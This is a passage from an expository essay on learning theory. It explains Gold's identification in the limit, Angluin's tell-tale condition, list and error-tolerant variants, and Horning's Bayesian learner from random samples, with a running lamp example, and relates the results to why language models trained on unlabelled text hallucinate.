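# Learning truth from positive examples only: what identification in the limit implies for language models

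## What it means to learn from true statements alone

Inductive inference is the part of learning theory that studies how a learner gets from examples to a general rule. One of its oldest questions concerns learners that see only positive examples, which are cases where the rule holds. E. Mark Gold gave this question its standard mathematical form in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), partly motivated by how children learn to speak. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, describe the situation Gold wanted to capture. The people around a child speak in valid sentences, seldom give invalid ones as warnings, and rarely correct the child's mistakes, yet the child supposedly still learns a grammar.

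Gold treated a language as a set of strings, and the mathematics doesn't depend on what the strings are. They can be claims about the world, in which case the language to be learned is the set of true claims. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) take this view in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, where each possible language is a "world" that determines which statements are accurate. The old question about grammar then becomes whether a learner that sees only true statements can work out which statements are true and which are false.

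### The setting

Begin with a domain of statements, possibly infinite, whose members fit on a numbered list. Some of them are true, and the set of all the true ones is the target set, K. The learner doesn't know K. It does know a collection of candidates, each of which is a set of statements that might be exactly the truths, and one of the candidates is K. (The older papers call K the target language.)

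In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) take knowing the collection to mean that the learner can ask whether any given candidate contains any given statement and get the right answer. The learner can't ask whether K contains a statement, because it doesn't know which candidate is K.

In an example about a lamp, statement n is "the lamp was lit on day n". In world n the lamp was lit on days 1 to n and never after, so the truths of world 7 are statements 1 to 7. In one further world the lamp was lit every day, so every statement is true. These worlds are the candidates. The domain contains no other statements, so none expresses that the lamp was off. In world 7 the lamp was off on day 8, but only the absence of statement 8 from K indicates this.

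The learner receives an endless sequence of evidence, one piece at a time. Gold's abstract, available in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, defines two ways of presenting it. A text lists the members of K in any order, with each appearing at least once. An informant lists every statement in the domain and labels each as belonging to K or not. A text for world 3 might begin 2, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1, 3 and must keep repeating these statements, because only three are true in that world. An informant for world 3 will eventually include statement 4 with the label "false".

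Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) point out in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* that a text may contain any number of repetitions, so a statement's absence so far doesn't prove that it is false. Suppose statements 1 to 7 have each appeared a million times and statement 8 has never appeared. K may be world 7, or the text may not have reached statement 8 yet.

After each example, the learner guesses a candidate. It identifies K in the limit if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it names K and never changes its answer again. It must do this for every text of K, whatever the order of the examples, and for every candidate in the collection. Lange and colleagues observe that the problem would be trivial without this last requirement, because a learner that always answers "world 7" identifies world 7. The theory therefore classifies whole collections, and Gold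 asked which ones allow a single learner to identify every member.

(There is a slightly weaker standard, which Charikar and colleagues use. It asks only that every guess from some point on be correct. The two can differ when the same set is in the collection under several names and the learner keeps hopping between them. Each lamp world has just one name, so here they agree.)

### Being right without knowing it

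Nobody tells the learner whether a guess was right or when it has settled on the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. In an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, the collection has two members, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. The learner guesses "even length" until it sees a string of odd length, then switches for good. It changes its guess at most once and always ends up right. But no number of examples fixed in advance can guarantee a correct guess, because an adversary can show that many even-length strings whichever set is the real one. If K is the set of even-length strings, the learner is right from the start but can never be sure of it.

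The same entry has an example about ravens that at first looks like the lamp example. An ornithologist inspects ravens one by one and keeps conjecturing that all ravens are black until one of another colour appears. This bold policy is reliable because if all the observed ravens are black, the conjecture stands and is correct, and if one isn't, the ornithologist sees it and drops the conjecture.

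The second half of that argument fails in the lamp example. Suppose K is world 7 and the learner guesses that the lamp was lit every day. The guess is wrong, but the text contains only statements 1 to 7, all consistent with it, so no counterexample like the white raven will appear. This error, guessing a set that properly contains K, is called overgeneralisation. Positive examples can't expose it, since every member of K also belongs to the larger set. Guessing too small a set is much less dangerous. If the learner guesses world 5 when K is world 7, statements 6 and 7 are bound to appear, and either one refutes the guess.

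A cautious learner always names the smallest world that fits the statements so far, which is the world numbered by the latest day seen. In world n, its guess is right once statement n has appeared. But if the lamp never goes out, the learner keeps raising its guess and never answers "every day". A learner that always answers "every day" is right only in that world. Gold's theorem shows that no compromise between the two works in every world. For example, a learner that switches permanently to "every day" after a thousand new days in a row goes wrong in world 5,000 when the text lists the days in order.

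The difficulty disappears with an informant, which presents false statements as well as true ones and labels each. The collection and the learner's task stay the same. The learner guesses "every day" until it meets a statement labelled false, and from then on it names the world numbered by the latest day labelled true. If the lamp never goes out, no false label arrives and the first guess stands. If K is world n, a false label and statement n both eventually arrive, and after that the guess is correct and doesn't change.

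### Four tasks

Naming K exactly is demanding. A learner could do something useful without it, and much of the recent theory studies how much difference a weaker requirement makes. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) places several tasks in a hierarchy, from identification, the hardest, to producing new examples, the easiest. The learner gets the same evidence in both, and only the required output differs. Four tasks need to be distinguished: naming K, approximating K, producing new members of K, and judging whether given statements belong to K.

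Approximation usually comes with a change from arbitrary order to random sampling. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, start from an unknown probability distribution D over the whole domain, true and false statements alike. The learner sees independent draws from the true part only. It then outputs a set h, and its error is

D(h Δ K),

the probability that a statement drawn from D lies in exactly one of h and K. So the score counts truths left out and falsehoods let in, although the sample contains no falsehoods. The learner has to bring the error below any chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of examples it needs may depend on ε and δ but not on K or D. That is a stricter demand about time than anything in Gold's model, where the learner may take as long as a particular target and a particular text require.

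Suppose D is uniform over days 1 to 20 and K is world 10. A learner that guesses world 9 gets only day 10 wrong, an error of 1/20. One that guesses "every day" gets days 11 to 20 wrong, an error of 1/2, and no sample from days 1 to 10 will reveal the mistake. Ben-David and colleagues trace the interest in such one-sided data to Leslie Valiant, who founded this statistical style of learning theory. He remarked that one may be willing to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed but prefer not to discuss those of non-elephants.

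Approximation can also be defined without probabilities. Kleinberg and colleagues let the learner settle on a set that differs from K in at most finitely many members. This greatly relaxes the requirement for the lamp, because any two of the finite worlds differ on finitely many days, so each counts as an approximation to any other. The learner only has to determine whether the lamp ever goes out.

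Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced the task of producing new truths. At each step the learner outputs a statement, and it succeeds if from some point on every output belongs to K and has not yet appeared in the text. It never has to say what K is. In their example with two sets of strings, if every string so far has had even length, the learner can't tell which set is K. It can still go on producing correct strings, because any unseen string of even length belongs to both sets. The task requires every candidate for K to be infinite. In world 7, a learner that has seen all seven truths has nothing new left to output, so the finite lamp worlds can't serve as targets for generation.

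Karbasi and colleagues study a learner that judges someone else's claims. They fix a set G, such as everything a language model might output, and ask the learner whether G lies entirely inside K. At each step, the learner can check whether finitely many statements belong to G. It succeeds if its verdicts are correct from some point on. If the learner knows that G is finite and knows its members, it can answer no until every member has appeared in the text, then answer yes. This is little more than lookup, and it treats a true statement as false until the text reaches it, but it works in the limit. The policy can fail when G is infinite. For example, if G contains every statement about the lamp, then G lies inside K only if the lamp never goes out, which is the same case in which both cautious and bold learners fail.

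### From the lamp to language models

The reason for applying this to language models is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in that text have no true/false labels and that the model gets "only positive examples of fluent language". That seems much like a text in Gold's sense. Karbasi and colleagues draw the same parallel and add that pretraining, like the formal models, largely lacks feedback on the learner's guesses.

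OpenAI's phrase refers to "fluent" language, which need not be true. If K is the set of fluent strings, pretraining supplies positive examples of K, and large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unmatched. If K is instead the set of true statements, the training text supplies positive examples only where it is true. "The lamp was lit on day 8" is equally good English whether K is world 7 or world 12. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's explanation, makes this distinction in its notation by dividing the set of plausible strings into valid strings and errors. A hallucination, in the sense of a plausible false statement, is one of these errors. Theorists of generation use the word more broadly, for any output outside K.

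The theory of learning truth from positive examples idealizes the data that language models learn from. It assumes that each statement is clearly true or false, but Karbasi and colleagues concede that real statements can be borderline, such as "the lamp was lit" for a day when it flickered for a minute. The theory also assumes that the data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues make this assumption but acknowledge that real training corpora inevitably contain errors and half-truths.

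The assumption that K is among the candidates is easier to overlook and probably matters more. It is usually called realizability, and Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) study what happens without it in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*. In the lamp example, a learner that has seen statement 5 may conclude that statements 1 to 4 are true, because every candidate that contains 5 also contains them. Ben-David and colleagues call the set of statements that a sample implies in this way its closure. But if the lamp was lit only on odd days, no candidate matches the truth, and the learner will assert with complete confidence that the lamp was lit on days 2 and 4. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju prove that if no assumption relates the data to the candidates, then for every generating algorithm there is some distribution on which it errs almost always, at infinitely many sample sizes.

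Other simplifications concern the learner, which has unlimited computing power, usually remembers every example, and in the basic version works without prompts. The standard of success is also unusual, because a generator in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model must stop making errors altogether after some finite time, whereas even sophisticated language models hallucinate regularly. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) start from this mismatch and study generators whose errors never stop but stay below a given rate.

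Karbasi and colleagues argue that the idealisations make negative results stronger, because a task that is impossible with clean data, sharp truths and unlimited computation will still be impossible in messier conditions. That seems right for the assumptions that help the learner, but not for those that make its task harder. One of the latter is that examples may arrive in the worst possible order, although Karbasi and colleagues say their own results also hold for random data. Another is that the learner never sees a statement labelled false. This matches practice only during pretraining, since developers then train their models with human feedback that marks some answers as bad. Positive results call for caution about the assumptions that help the learner, because success on a clean text with K among the candidates may depend on those conditions.

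## Which sets of truths can be identified, and why most cannot

In the lamp example, the cautious learner fails if the lamp never goes out, and the bold one fails if it does. Gold's theorem shows that every possible learner likewise fails in at least one case. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short version of the proof that matches the lamp example exactly.

### The adversary's text

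Suppose someone claims that a learner can identify every lamp world. An adversary chooses the text and can work out how the learner will respond to any sequence of examples. The adversary repeats statement 1, "the lamp was lit on day 1", until the learner guesses world 1. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the learner guesses world 2, and continues in the same way for each later day.

The learner may never give the guess that the adversary is waiting for. If this happens at day 7, the text runs through statements 1 to 6 and then repeats statement 7 forever. This is a legitimate text for world 7 because it contains exactly the truths of that world. But the learner never guesses world 7 after statement 7 appears, so it doesn't identify world 7.

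Otherwise the adversary goes on to present the statements for every day. The text then contains every statement, so it is a text for the world where the lamp never goes out. On this text the learner guesses world 1, later world 2, later world 3, and so on without end. It never settles on the world where the lamp never goes out, so it fails to identify that world.

The adversary is only a way to explain the proof. As Johnson notes, nobody has to know what the learner is thinking, because the proof needs only the existence of a bad world and a bad text. The proof also holds however the learner arrives at its guesses. Perfect memory, a preference for simple hypotheses, or even the ability to compute things that no computer can would not help, because whenever the learner commits to "every day", the examples so far also fit a finite world.

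The argument works for any infinite chain of candidates in which each properly contains the one before, provided that the union of the chain is also a candidate. Adding more candidates can't help, since a learner that identified the larger collection would identify the smaller one too. Gold's theorem concerns collections that contain every finite set and at least one infinite set, and these always contain such a chain. To build one, we can number the members of the infinite set and take the set containing the first member, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. Each of these sets is finite and therefore a candidate, and their union is the infinite set, which is also a candidate.

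Lange and colleagues apply the theorem to the standard families of formal languages. The regular languages are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. The context-free languages also include sets that require nesting, such as the strings of properly matched brackets. No learner can identify either family from positive examples, because both contain all the finite sets and many infinite ones. The theorem discouraged people at first because these families are among the simplest that computer scientists use.

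Identification can be impossible even when every candidate set is infinite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove this for a collection of arithmetic progressions that includes the set of all integers, the integers from 0 upwards, from −1 upwards, from −2 upwards, and so on. The adversary keeps adding higher numbers to the text until the learner guesses the current lower limit, then adds a lower number and repeats.

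Gold found one exception, which Johnson describes in an appendix. A computable learner can identify every set that a program can list if two conditions hold. First, a restricted kind of program must produce the text, roughly one whose loops all have a length fixed before they start. Second, the learner must be allowed to answer with any program that lists the members of K. The learner can then go through the restricted programs in order and settle on the first whose output matches the text, because that program is a description of K. This method relies on the order of the examples, which carries no information when an adversary is free to choose it.

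### Tell-tales

Identification can fail even without an endless rising chain. Suppose a lamp was lit every day except at most one. The candidates are "every day" and, for each i, "every day but day i". They form no endless rising chain, since no set that lacks one day contains another such set. Charikar and colleagues use essentially this collection, with integers in place of days, to show that identification can still fail. The adversary withholds day 1 and lists the other days in order until the learner guesses "every day but day 1". Then the adversary reveals day 1 and does the same with a later day that has not yet appeared. If the learner always ends up guessing that the withheld day is missing, every day eventually appears, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. If it never makes that guess for some withheld day, it fails in the case where the lamp was off on that day.

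In both lamp collections the trouble comes from the candidate "every day". However many of its members the learner has seen, some smaller candidate contains them all. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin turned this observation into an exact condition. A tell-tale of a candidate L is a finite set T of members of L such that no candidate L′ satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

A tell-tale for a candidate set L is a finite subset T of L such that every candidate strictly inside L lacks at least one member of T. A learner that guesses L after seeing all of T may still be wrong, but it cannot be overgeneralising. Angluin proved that, if computing limits are ignored, a learner can identify a collection of candidates in the limit if and only if every candidate has a tell-tale.

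To prove that tell-tales are sufficient, put the candidates on a numbered list L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and let Tᵢ be a tell-tale of Lᵢ. If S is the set of statements seen so far, the learner guesses the first i for which

Tᵢ ⊆ S ⊆ Lᵢ.

The learner must guess a set that contains all the data so far and whose entire tell-tale appears in the data. If no candidate qualifies yet, it can guess anything.

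Let z be the first number at which K appears on the list. The learner settles on z once z qualifies and none of the finitely many candidates before it does. Take one of those earlier candidates, Lᵢ. If K has a member that Lᵢ lacks, that member eventually appears in the text, and Lᵢ never qualifies again. Otherwise Lᵢ contains all of K and something more, because K doesn't appear on the list before z. K is then a candidate strictly inside Lᵢ, so K can't contain all of Tᵢ. Some member of Tᵢ is therefore false and never appears in the text, so Lᵢ never qualifies. All of K's own tell-tale appears after finitely many examples, so the learner eventually guesses z and never changes its guess.

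This is how the learner gets around the problem that positive examples can't expose an overgeneral guess. The overgeneral candidate never qualifies, because part of the evidence it requires is false and so never appears among the examples.

The proof that tell-tales are necessary starts from a learner that identifies every candidate. Let L be one of them. A locking sequence for L is a finite sequence of members of L after which the learner guesses L and keeps guessing L, whatever further members of L it sees. Lange and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Lenore and Manuel Blum.

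A learner that identifies L must have a locking sequence for L. If it had none, then after any finite sequence of members of L, either its guess would already be something other than L, or some further members of L would lead it to such a guess. An adversary could therefore lead the learner to a wrong guess, present the first member of L, lead the learner to a wrong guess again, present the second member, and so on. The resulting sequence would contain every member of L and nothing else, so it would be a text for L on which the learner is wrong infinitely often. This contradicts the assumption that the learner identifies L.

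Let T be the set of statements in the locking sequence, which is a finite subset of L. Suppose that some candidate L′ contained T and lay strictly inside L. The locking sequence followed by a text for L′ would itself be a text for L′, because every statement in it belongs to L′ and every member of L′ appears. But every statement also belongs to L, so the learner would keep guessing L forever and fail to identify L′. Hence there is no such L′, and T is a tell-tale of L.

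The second half of the proof shows why a successful learner needs tell-tales. The learner must commit to L on some finite evidence. If that evidence also fits a smaller candidate, the learner is wrong whenever the smaller candidate is the truth.

### Lamps, multiples and patterns

In the original lamp collection, statement n alone is a tell-tale of world n, because every smaller world lacks it. The infinite world has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its statements has a latest day m, and the smaller world m contains them all. Including the infinite world makes the collection impossible to identify. Without it, the cautious learner identifies every remaining world.

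A finite collection always satisfies the condition. For each candidate L, we can form a tell-tale by taking, for every candidate strictly inside L, one member of L that the smaller candidate lacks. Only infinite collections can therefore fail the condition, but some satisfy it, as the example of a different lamp shows.

Suppose the lamp is lit on every i-th day, for some unknown i, so that candidate i is the set of multiples of i. The number i alone is then a tell-tale for candidate i. If candidate j contains i, then j divides i, so every multiple of i is also a multiple of j. Candidate j therefore contains all of candidate i and can't lie strictly inside it.

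Suppose the lamp was lit every sixth day and the text begins 12, 18, 30, 6. The learner from Angluin's proof first guesses 12. After 18 appears, no candidate qualifies, because neither 12 nor 18 divides the other. The learner has no grounded guess until 6 appears, and then it guesses 6 forever. A learner that guesses the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far reaches 6 sooner, after the second example. Both learners succeed in every world, however, and the condition concerns only whether some learner does.

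This collection also contains endless chains. The multiples of 1 contain the multiples of 2, which contain the multiples of 4, then of 8, and so on. These chains don't prevent identification here because they descend. A learner that has seen day 12 needs to consider only six candidates, one for each divisor of 12 (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12). In the original lamp collection, by contrast, day 12 belongs to world 12 and every later world.

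Angluin calls this property finite thickness, meaning that each statement belongs to only finitely many candidates. It guarantees that every candidate L has a tell-tale, which we can build starting from any member s of L. Only finitely many candidates contain s, so only finitely many of them lie strictly inside L. For each of those, we add a member of L that the smaller candidate lacks. The resulting set is finite, and no candidate strictly inside L contains all of it.

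Pattern languages are Angluin's best-known example. A pattern is a string of fixed letters and variables, and its language is the set of strings made by replacing each variable with a non-empty string of letters, using the same replacement wherever that variable occurs. The pattern xx produces aa, bb, abab and every other string that consists of a shorter string written twice. The pattern xy produces every string of at least two letters.

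Variables can't be replaced with empty strings, so a string of length 5 can come only from a pattern of length 5 or less. There are finitely many such patterns, up to renaming of variables. The collection therefore has finite thickness, and a learner can identify it. With the alphabet a and b, the strings aa and bb form a tell-tale for the pattern xx. Only x, xx and xy can produce both strings, and the languages of x and xy are larger than that of xx.

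The result depends on the rule that a variable can't be replaced by the empty string. Without that rule, patterns of any length can produce the string aa, so the collection no longer has finite thickness. Lange and colleagues report that whether this modified collection is identifiable remained an open question for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it isn't for several alphabet sizes.

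Allowing unions of candidates can also make a learnable collection unlearnable. Suppose there are infinitely many statements, and the candidates are every set with a single statement, plus the set of all statements. Each statement belongs to exactly two candidates, so the collection has finite thickness. The learner still succeeds if the target may be a union of up to ten candidates, or any other fixed number, which Lange and colleagues give as a general result about finite thickness. But if a union can include any number of candidates, every finite set becomes a possible target alongside the infinite one, and Gold's theorem applies.

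### What a computable learner needs

Angluin's learner uses the tell-tales, but their existence doesn't guarantee that a program can find them. For computable learners, the full theorem therefore also requires a single procedure that, for each i, lists the members of a tell-tale of Lᵢ. The procedure need not indicate when the list is complete.

After n examples, a computable learner runs this procedure for n steps on each of the first n candidates and uses the parts of the tell-tales that have appeared so far. Each tell-tale is finite, so its list is eventually complete, though the learner gets no signal when this happens. Because there are finitely many candidates up to K, all their lists are complete after some time, and the earlier proof applies from then on. Before then, an incomplete tell-tale may lead the learner to make an overgeneral guess.

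For some collections, every program that identifies the truth must sometimes overgeneralise, at least for a while. Lange and colleagues describe one such collection. In lamp terms, there are infinitely many lamps, one for each computer program, and every statement mentions the lamp it is about. The truth concerns just one lamp. For lamp k, "lit every day" is always a candidate. If program k eventually halts when given its own number as input, then "lit up to day m" is also a candidate for each m up to the number of steps it takes. If program k runs for ever, "lit every day" is the only candidate.

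A computable learner can identify this collection. Once it has determined which lamp the text is about, it guesses "every day" and starts running the corresponding program. If the program halts after t steps, the lamp may have gone out on or before day t, so the learner switches to the smallest finite candidate that fits the data. It returns to "every day" if a day later than t appears.

This learner sometimes overgeneralises. Suppose the lamp was lit on days 1 to 7 only and the program takes a million steps to halt. The learner may see all seven truths and still guess "every day" until the program halts. It then corrects itself using only further computation about the candidates, since the text can't reveal the error.

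A learning program that never overgeneralised could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually halts. To test program k, we would present the days of lamp k in order until the learner guessed "every day", as it eventually must because "every day" is a candidate. Suppose it makes this guess at day m. If program k halted after m or more steps, "lit up to day m" would also be a candidate, and the guess would be an overgeneralisation. So program k either halts in fewer than m steps or never halts, and running it for m steps shows which. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem. A computable learner can therefore identify some collections only by overgeneralising for a time.

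A program can avoid overgeneralising if there is a stronger procedure that lists each tell-tale and then stops, because the learner can then wait for the whole tell-tale before it guesses.

### Weaker demands

A slightly weaker standard than identification lets the learner keep switching between names for the same set. This does not change which collections of sets a learner with unlimited computing power can learn. The locking argument depends only on guesses of a set other than L, so it works whatever names the learner uses, and tell-tales remain necessary.

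It does help computable learners. Lange and colleagues report that under this standard tell-tales only have to exist, and no procedure for listing them is needed. But this advantage depends on letting the learner guess programs that list a set's members but may not be able to determine whether a given statement belongs to it. If every guess comes with a working membership test, the learner can stop switching by keeping its old guess until an example contradicts it, or until comparing the old and new guesses on more and more statements reveals a difference. The relaxation thus addresses a computational problem, so it doesn't help with the lamp, where the learner lacks evidence.

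A looser standard allows errors in the final guess. *Two Variations of Inductive Inference of Languages from Positive Data* (Tabe and Zeugmann, 1995) adapts tell-tales to this case. If the final guess may differ from K in at most *a* statements, each candidate L needs a finite subset T such that every candidate between T and L differs from L in at most *a* statements. If the final guess may contain any finite number of errors, the candidates between T and L can differ from L in any finite number of statements. A computable learner again needs a procedure that lists these finite subsets.

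The original lamp collection can't be identified even under the most lenient version. The learner is allowed to confuse world 7 with world 12, but it still can't find out whether the lamp ever goes out, because any finite set of days fits inside some finite world, and that world lacks infinitely many of the days in "every day". Tabe and Zeugmann prove the same result for every collection that contains all the finite sets and an infinite set.

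The lamp that was lit every day except at most one becomes identifiable if the learner is allowed one error. Lange, Grieser and Zeugmann (2005), in *Inductive Inference of Approximations for Recursive Concepts*, note that the learner can answer "every day" before it has seen any data, and it will be wrong about at most one day. But this learner ignores its evidence, so if the lamp was off on day 40, it will assert for ever that the lamp was lit that day. If the lamp may have been off on exactly two days or none, two errors are enough, and Tabe and Zeugmann show that one isn't. Every increase in the permitted number of errors makes some new collection identifiable.

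The learner could also keep several guesses at once. In the original lamp problem, the cautious learner's guess, "lit up to the last day seen", and the bold learner's guess, "lit every day", are enough together, because in every world one of the two succeeds. Charikar and colleagues determine exactly when a list of k guesses is enough, in the sense that from some point on every list contains K.

Their condition is recursive. For a list of two, every candidate L must have a finite subset T such that each candidate that contains T and lies strictly inside L has an ordinary tell-tale. For a list of three, these inner candidates only have to meet the condition for a list of two, and so on for longer lists. The infinite lamp world meets the condition for a list of two because all the worlds inside it have ordinary tell-tales.

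With a list of two guesses, the learner chooses the first by Angluin's rule, using these weaker tell-tales. That guess settles either on K or on a larger candidate L whose weaker tell-tale T contains only truths. If it settles on L, then K is one of the candidates that contain T and lie strictly inside L. These candidates all have ordinary tell-tales, so the learner applies Angluin's rule among them and finds K with its second guess.

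Two guesses aren't always enough. Let the candidates be all sets of days that lack at most two days. The adversary starts revealing every day, one at a time, and waits until "every day" is on the learner's list. It then withholds some day i that hasn't appeared yet and waits for "all but i". If "every day" has dropped off the list by then, the adversary reveals day i and starts again. Otherwise, it withholds a second day j and waits for "all but i and j". The list holds only two guesses, so when this third set is added, either "every day" or "all but i" must be missing. The adversary then reveals the withheld days that belong to the missing set and continues.

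If one of these waits never ends, the learner fails on the set the adversary is waiting for. If every wait ends, the adversary may return to "every day" infinitely often. The text then contains all the days, but the list lacks "every day" infinitely often, so the learner fails on that set. Or, after some point, the adversary may return only to one particular "all but i", and the learner fails on that set. In the same way, Charikar and colleagues show that if the lamp may have been off on up to k days, the learner needs k + 1 guesses. If it may have been off on any finite number of days, no list of fixed length is enough.

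Tabe and Zeugmann relate lists to errors by showing that if a learner can identify a collection with at most *a* errors, a team of *a* + 1 learners can identify it with none. This means that one member of the team settles on *K*. The original learner can be modified to settle on a set that contains *K* and at most *a* falsehoods. One member of the team guesses this set. Another removes the first statement in it that the text has not presented, another removes the first two such statements, and so on. Once the text has presented every truth that comes before the last falsehood in the set, the member that removes as many statements as there are falsehoods guesses *K*.

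This conversion needs a fixed limit on the number of errors. If the lamp may have been off on any finite number of days, a learner that tolerates finitely many errors can succeed by guessing that it was on every day, but no list of guesses of fixed length is enough. For the original lamp, a list of two guesses is enough, but a learner limited to one guess fails even if it is allowed any finite number of errors. So neither relaxation is stronger than the other.

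Tabe and Zeugmann proved in 1995 that every collection a team of computable learners can identify must satisfy the nested condition. They left open whether a computable version of the condition was also sufficient. Charikar and colleagues prove that the nested condition is sufficient for learners with unlimited computing power.

They also show that a list of k guesses is enough exactly when the collection can be split into k parts, each of which a learner can identify with a single guess. The original lamp collection splits into the finite worlds, which the cautious learner identifies, and the infinite world, which the bold learner identifies. Combining two identifiable collections can therefore produce an unidentifiable one.

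In the standard theory of classification, lists of this kind give no extra power when the examples are labelled, because a learner with k hypotheses can test them all on fresh examples and keep the best. This test isn't available when the learner sees only positive examples. In world 7, both of its standing guesses agree with every statement that will ever appear in the text, so the learner can have the right answer on its list and never find out which guess is right.

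### What the theorem doesn't show about children

Cognitive scientists know Gold's theorem mostly from a debate about innate knowledge. Gold proved that many collections of languages cannot be learned from correct sentences alone, which is how children seem to learn. Some researchers concluded that children must start with inborn constraints on which languages they consider. Others rejected this argument and criticised the theorem, and Johnson finds mistakes on both sides.

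The difficulty of identifying a language from positive examples comes from how the candidate languages overlap. The proof does not depend on the internal structure of any language. A single language is trivial to identify, however complex it is. An infinite collection is also easy if no two of its languages share a sentence, because the first example identifies the language. Several critics thought instead that the theorem was about complicated grammars. Terrence Deacon, for example, attributed the difficulty to the hidden hierarchical structure of sentences.

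Gold's theorem covers all learners, so it holds despite other critics' objection that children have biases and limited memories while Gold's learner supposedly tests every possible grammar. It also covers learners that use indirect negative evidence, which the philosopher Jesse Prinz proposed as a way around the theorem. Such a learner predicts what it will hear and drops a hypothesis when the predicted sentences don't turn up. For example, a lamp learner might give up on "every day" after a thousand examples without a new day. This learner fails in the infinite world when the adversary repeats one statement a thousand times before each new one. A bias helps only if it rules out candidates, and then the learner no longer identifies the whole collection.

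The argument for innate constraints has a different flaw. Johnson distinguishes languages that are identifiable in Gold's sense from languages that children can acquire. Acquisition is harder in one respect, because identification has no deadline, while children learn their language within a few years, after perhaps 4.3 million sentences by one estimate he cites. It is easier in other respects, because children only have to cope with normal surroundings and end up with something close to the language around them. A collection of languages can therefore be acquirable without being identifiable, so the fact that children learn to speak doesn't show that inborn constraints have made human languages identifiable.

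Johnson compares the theorem's relevance to that of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for calculator makers. No calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, but the truths it misses don't come up in ordinary use. He thinks the texts that defeat a learner are similarly remote from a child's experience. That is plausible for a text that repeats one sentence until the child makes a particular guess, but Johnson doesn't prove it for ordinary speech in general. Whether ordinary evidence is easier to learn from than an adversary's text depends on the process that produces the evidence.

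## What changes when the examples are random samples

The adversary in Gold's model controls the order of the examples, and the texts that defeat a learner depend on that control. Suppose instead that each example is drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution P that gives every truth a positive probability and every falsehood zero probability. Dana Angluin studied this setting in a 1988 report, *Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples*, and called such a distribution valid for K.

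Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that an endless series of these draws is a text for K with probability one. If a truth has probability p, the chance that it is missing from the first n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. The truths can be numbered, so the chance that any of them stays missing forever is also zero. A learner that identifies K from every text therefore also identifies it from random draws with probability one. Randomness might also help with collections that no learner can identify from every text. The text that defeats a lamp learner repeats each statement until the learner reacts, and random draws are very unlikely to do the same.

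### Absence as evidence

Suppose that in world n each of the n lit days is equally likely to be drawn, and the first five draws are 3, 9, 1, 10 and 6. Worlds 10 and 100 both contain all five days. But world 10 produces this sequence with probability (1/10)⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and world 100 with probability (1/100)⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The draws favour world 10 by 100,000 to 1, and every further draw within days 1 to 10 multiplies that ratio by ten. Among the candidates that contain all the examples, each draw favours the smaller ones, which cognitive scientists call the size principle. In world 100, nine draws in ten would on average fall after day 10, so the absence of such draws is evidence against that world.

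Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, built a learner on this kind of evidence. Its candidates are grammars whose rules carry probabilities, so that each grammar G gives every string x a probability P(x | G). The learner also starts with a prior probability P(G) for each grammar. After n examples it names the grammar with the largest value of

P(G) × P(x₁ | G) × … × P(xₙ | G),

which by Bayes' theorem is the most probable grammar given the examples.

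Horning explains why the learner can't just pick the simplest grammar that fits. A universal grammar, which generates every string, is simple and fits any positive examples. At the other extreme, a grammar that lists exactly the strings seen so far fits them tightly but is as complicated as the list. The product penalises the universal grammar for spreading its probability thinly and the list for its low prior.

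In Horning's worked example, the data are ten strings of a's and b's, such as aba, bbaa and aabb, with 32 letters in all. Each string has an even number of a's. Horning compares a grammar that generates exactly the non-empty strings with that property to the universal grammar. He measures complexity in bits, where each extra bit halves a probability. The universal grammar takes 15 bits and the even-a grammar 23, so the universal grammar starts out 256 times as probable. But the universal grammar has four options at each letter, which adds 2 bits, while the even-a grammar has three, which adds about 1.6. Over 32 letters, the totals come to 79 bits for the universal grammar and about 74 for the even-a grammar, so the even-a grammar ends up roughly 40 times as probable.

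Horning proves that the probability of a wrong guess falls to zero as the examples accumulate, whatever positive priors the learner starts with. Let G be the correct grammar and G′ a rival that gives some strings different probabilities. Each draw multiplies the odds of G′ against G by P(x | G′)/P(x | G). That factor sometimes exceeds one, but the average of its square root is

Σ √(P(x | G) · P(x | G′)),

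with the sum taken over all strings, and this is less than one whenever the two distributions differ. The expected square root of the odds therefore shrinks geometrically, so any finite number of rivals eventually fall far behind. Infinitely many rivals remain, and Horning treats them as a group. Moving enough grammars into the finite group makes the total prior probability of the rest as small as desired, and on average the draws don't raise their odds above the starting value.

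(If two grammars give every string the same probability, no data can separate them, and the learner names the one with the higher prior. The theorem is also a little weaker than identification in the limit. It makes wrong guesses ever less likely at each step, but by itself it doesn't guarantee that they stop.)

### The assumption that removes Gold's limit

Heinz (2010) argues in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics* that Horning got his result by restricting the data on which the learner has to succeed. Many authors have cited the result as evidence that statistical learners can do what Gold's learners can't, but Gold's theorem applies to Bayesian learners as much as to any others. Randomness alone isn't much of a restriction, as Clark and Lappin (2009) also point out, since "anything can be modelled by a stochastic process".

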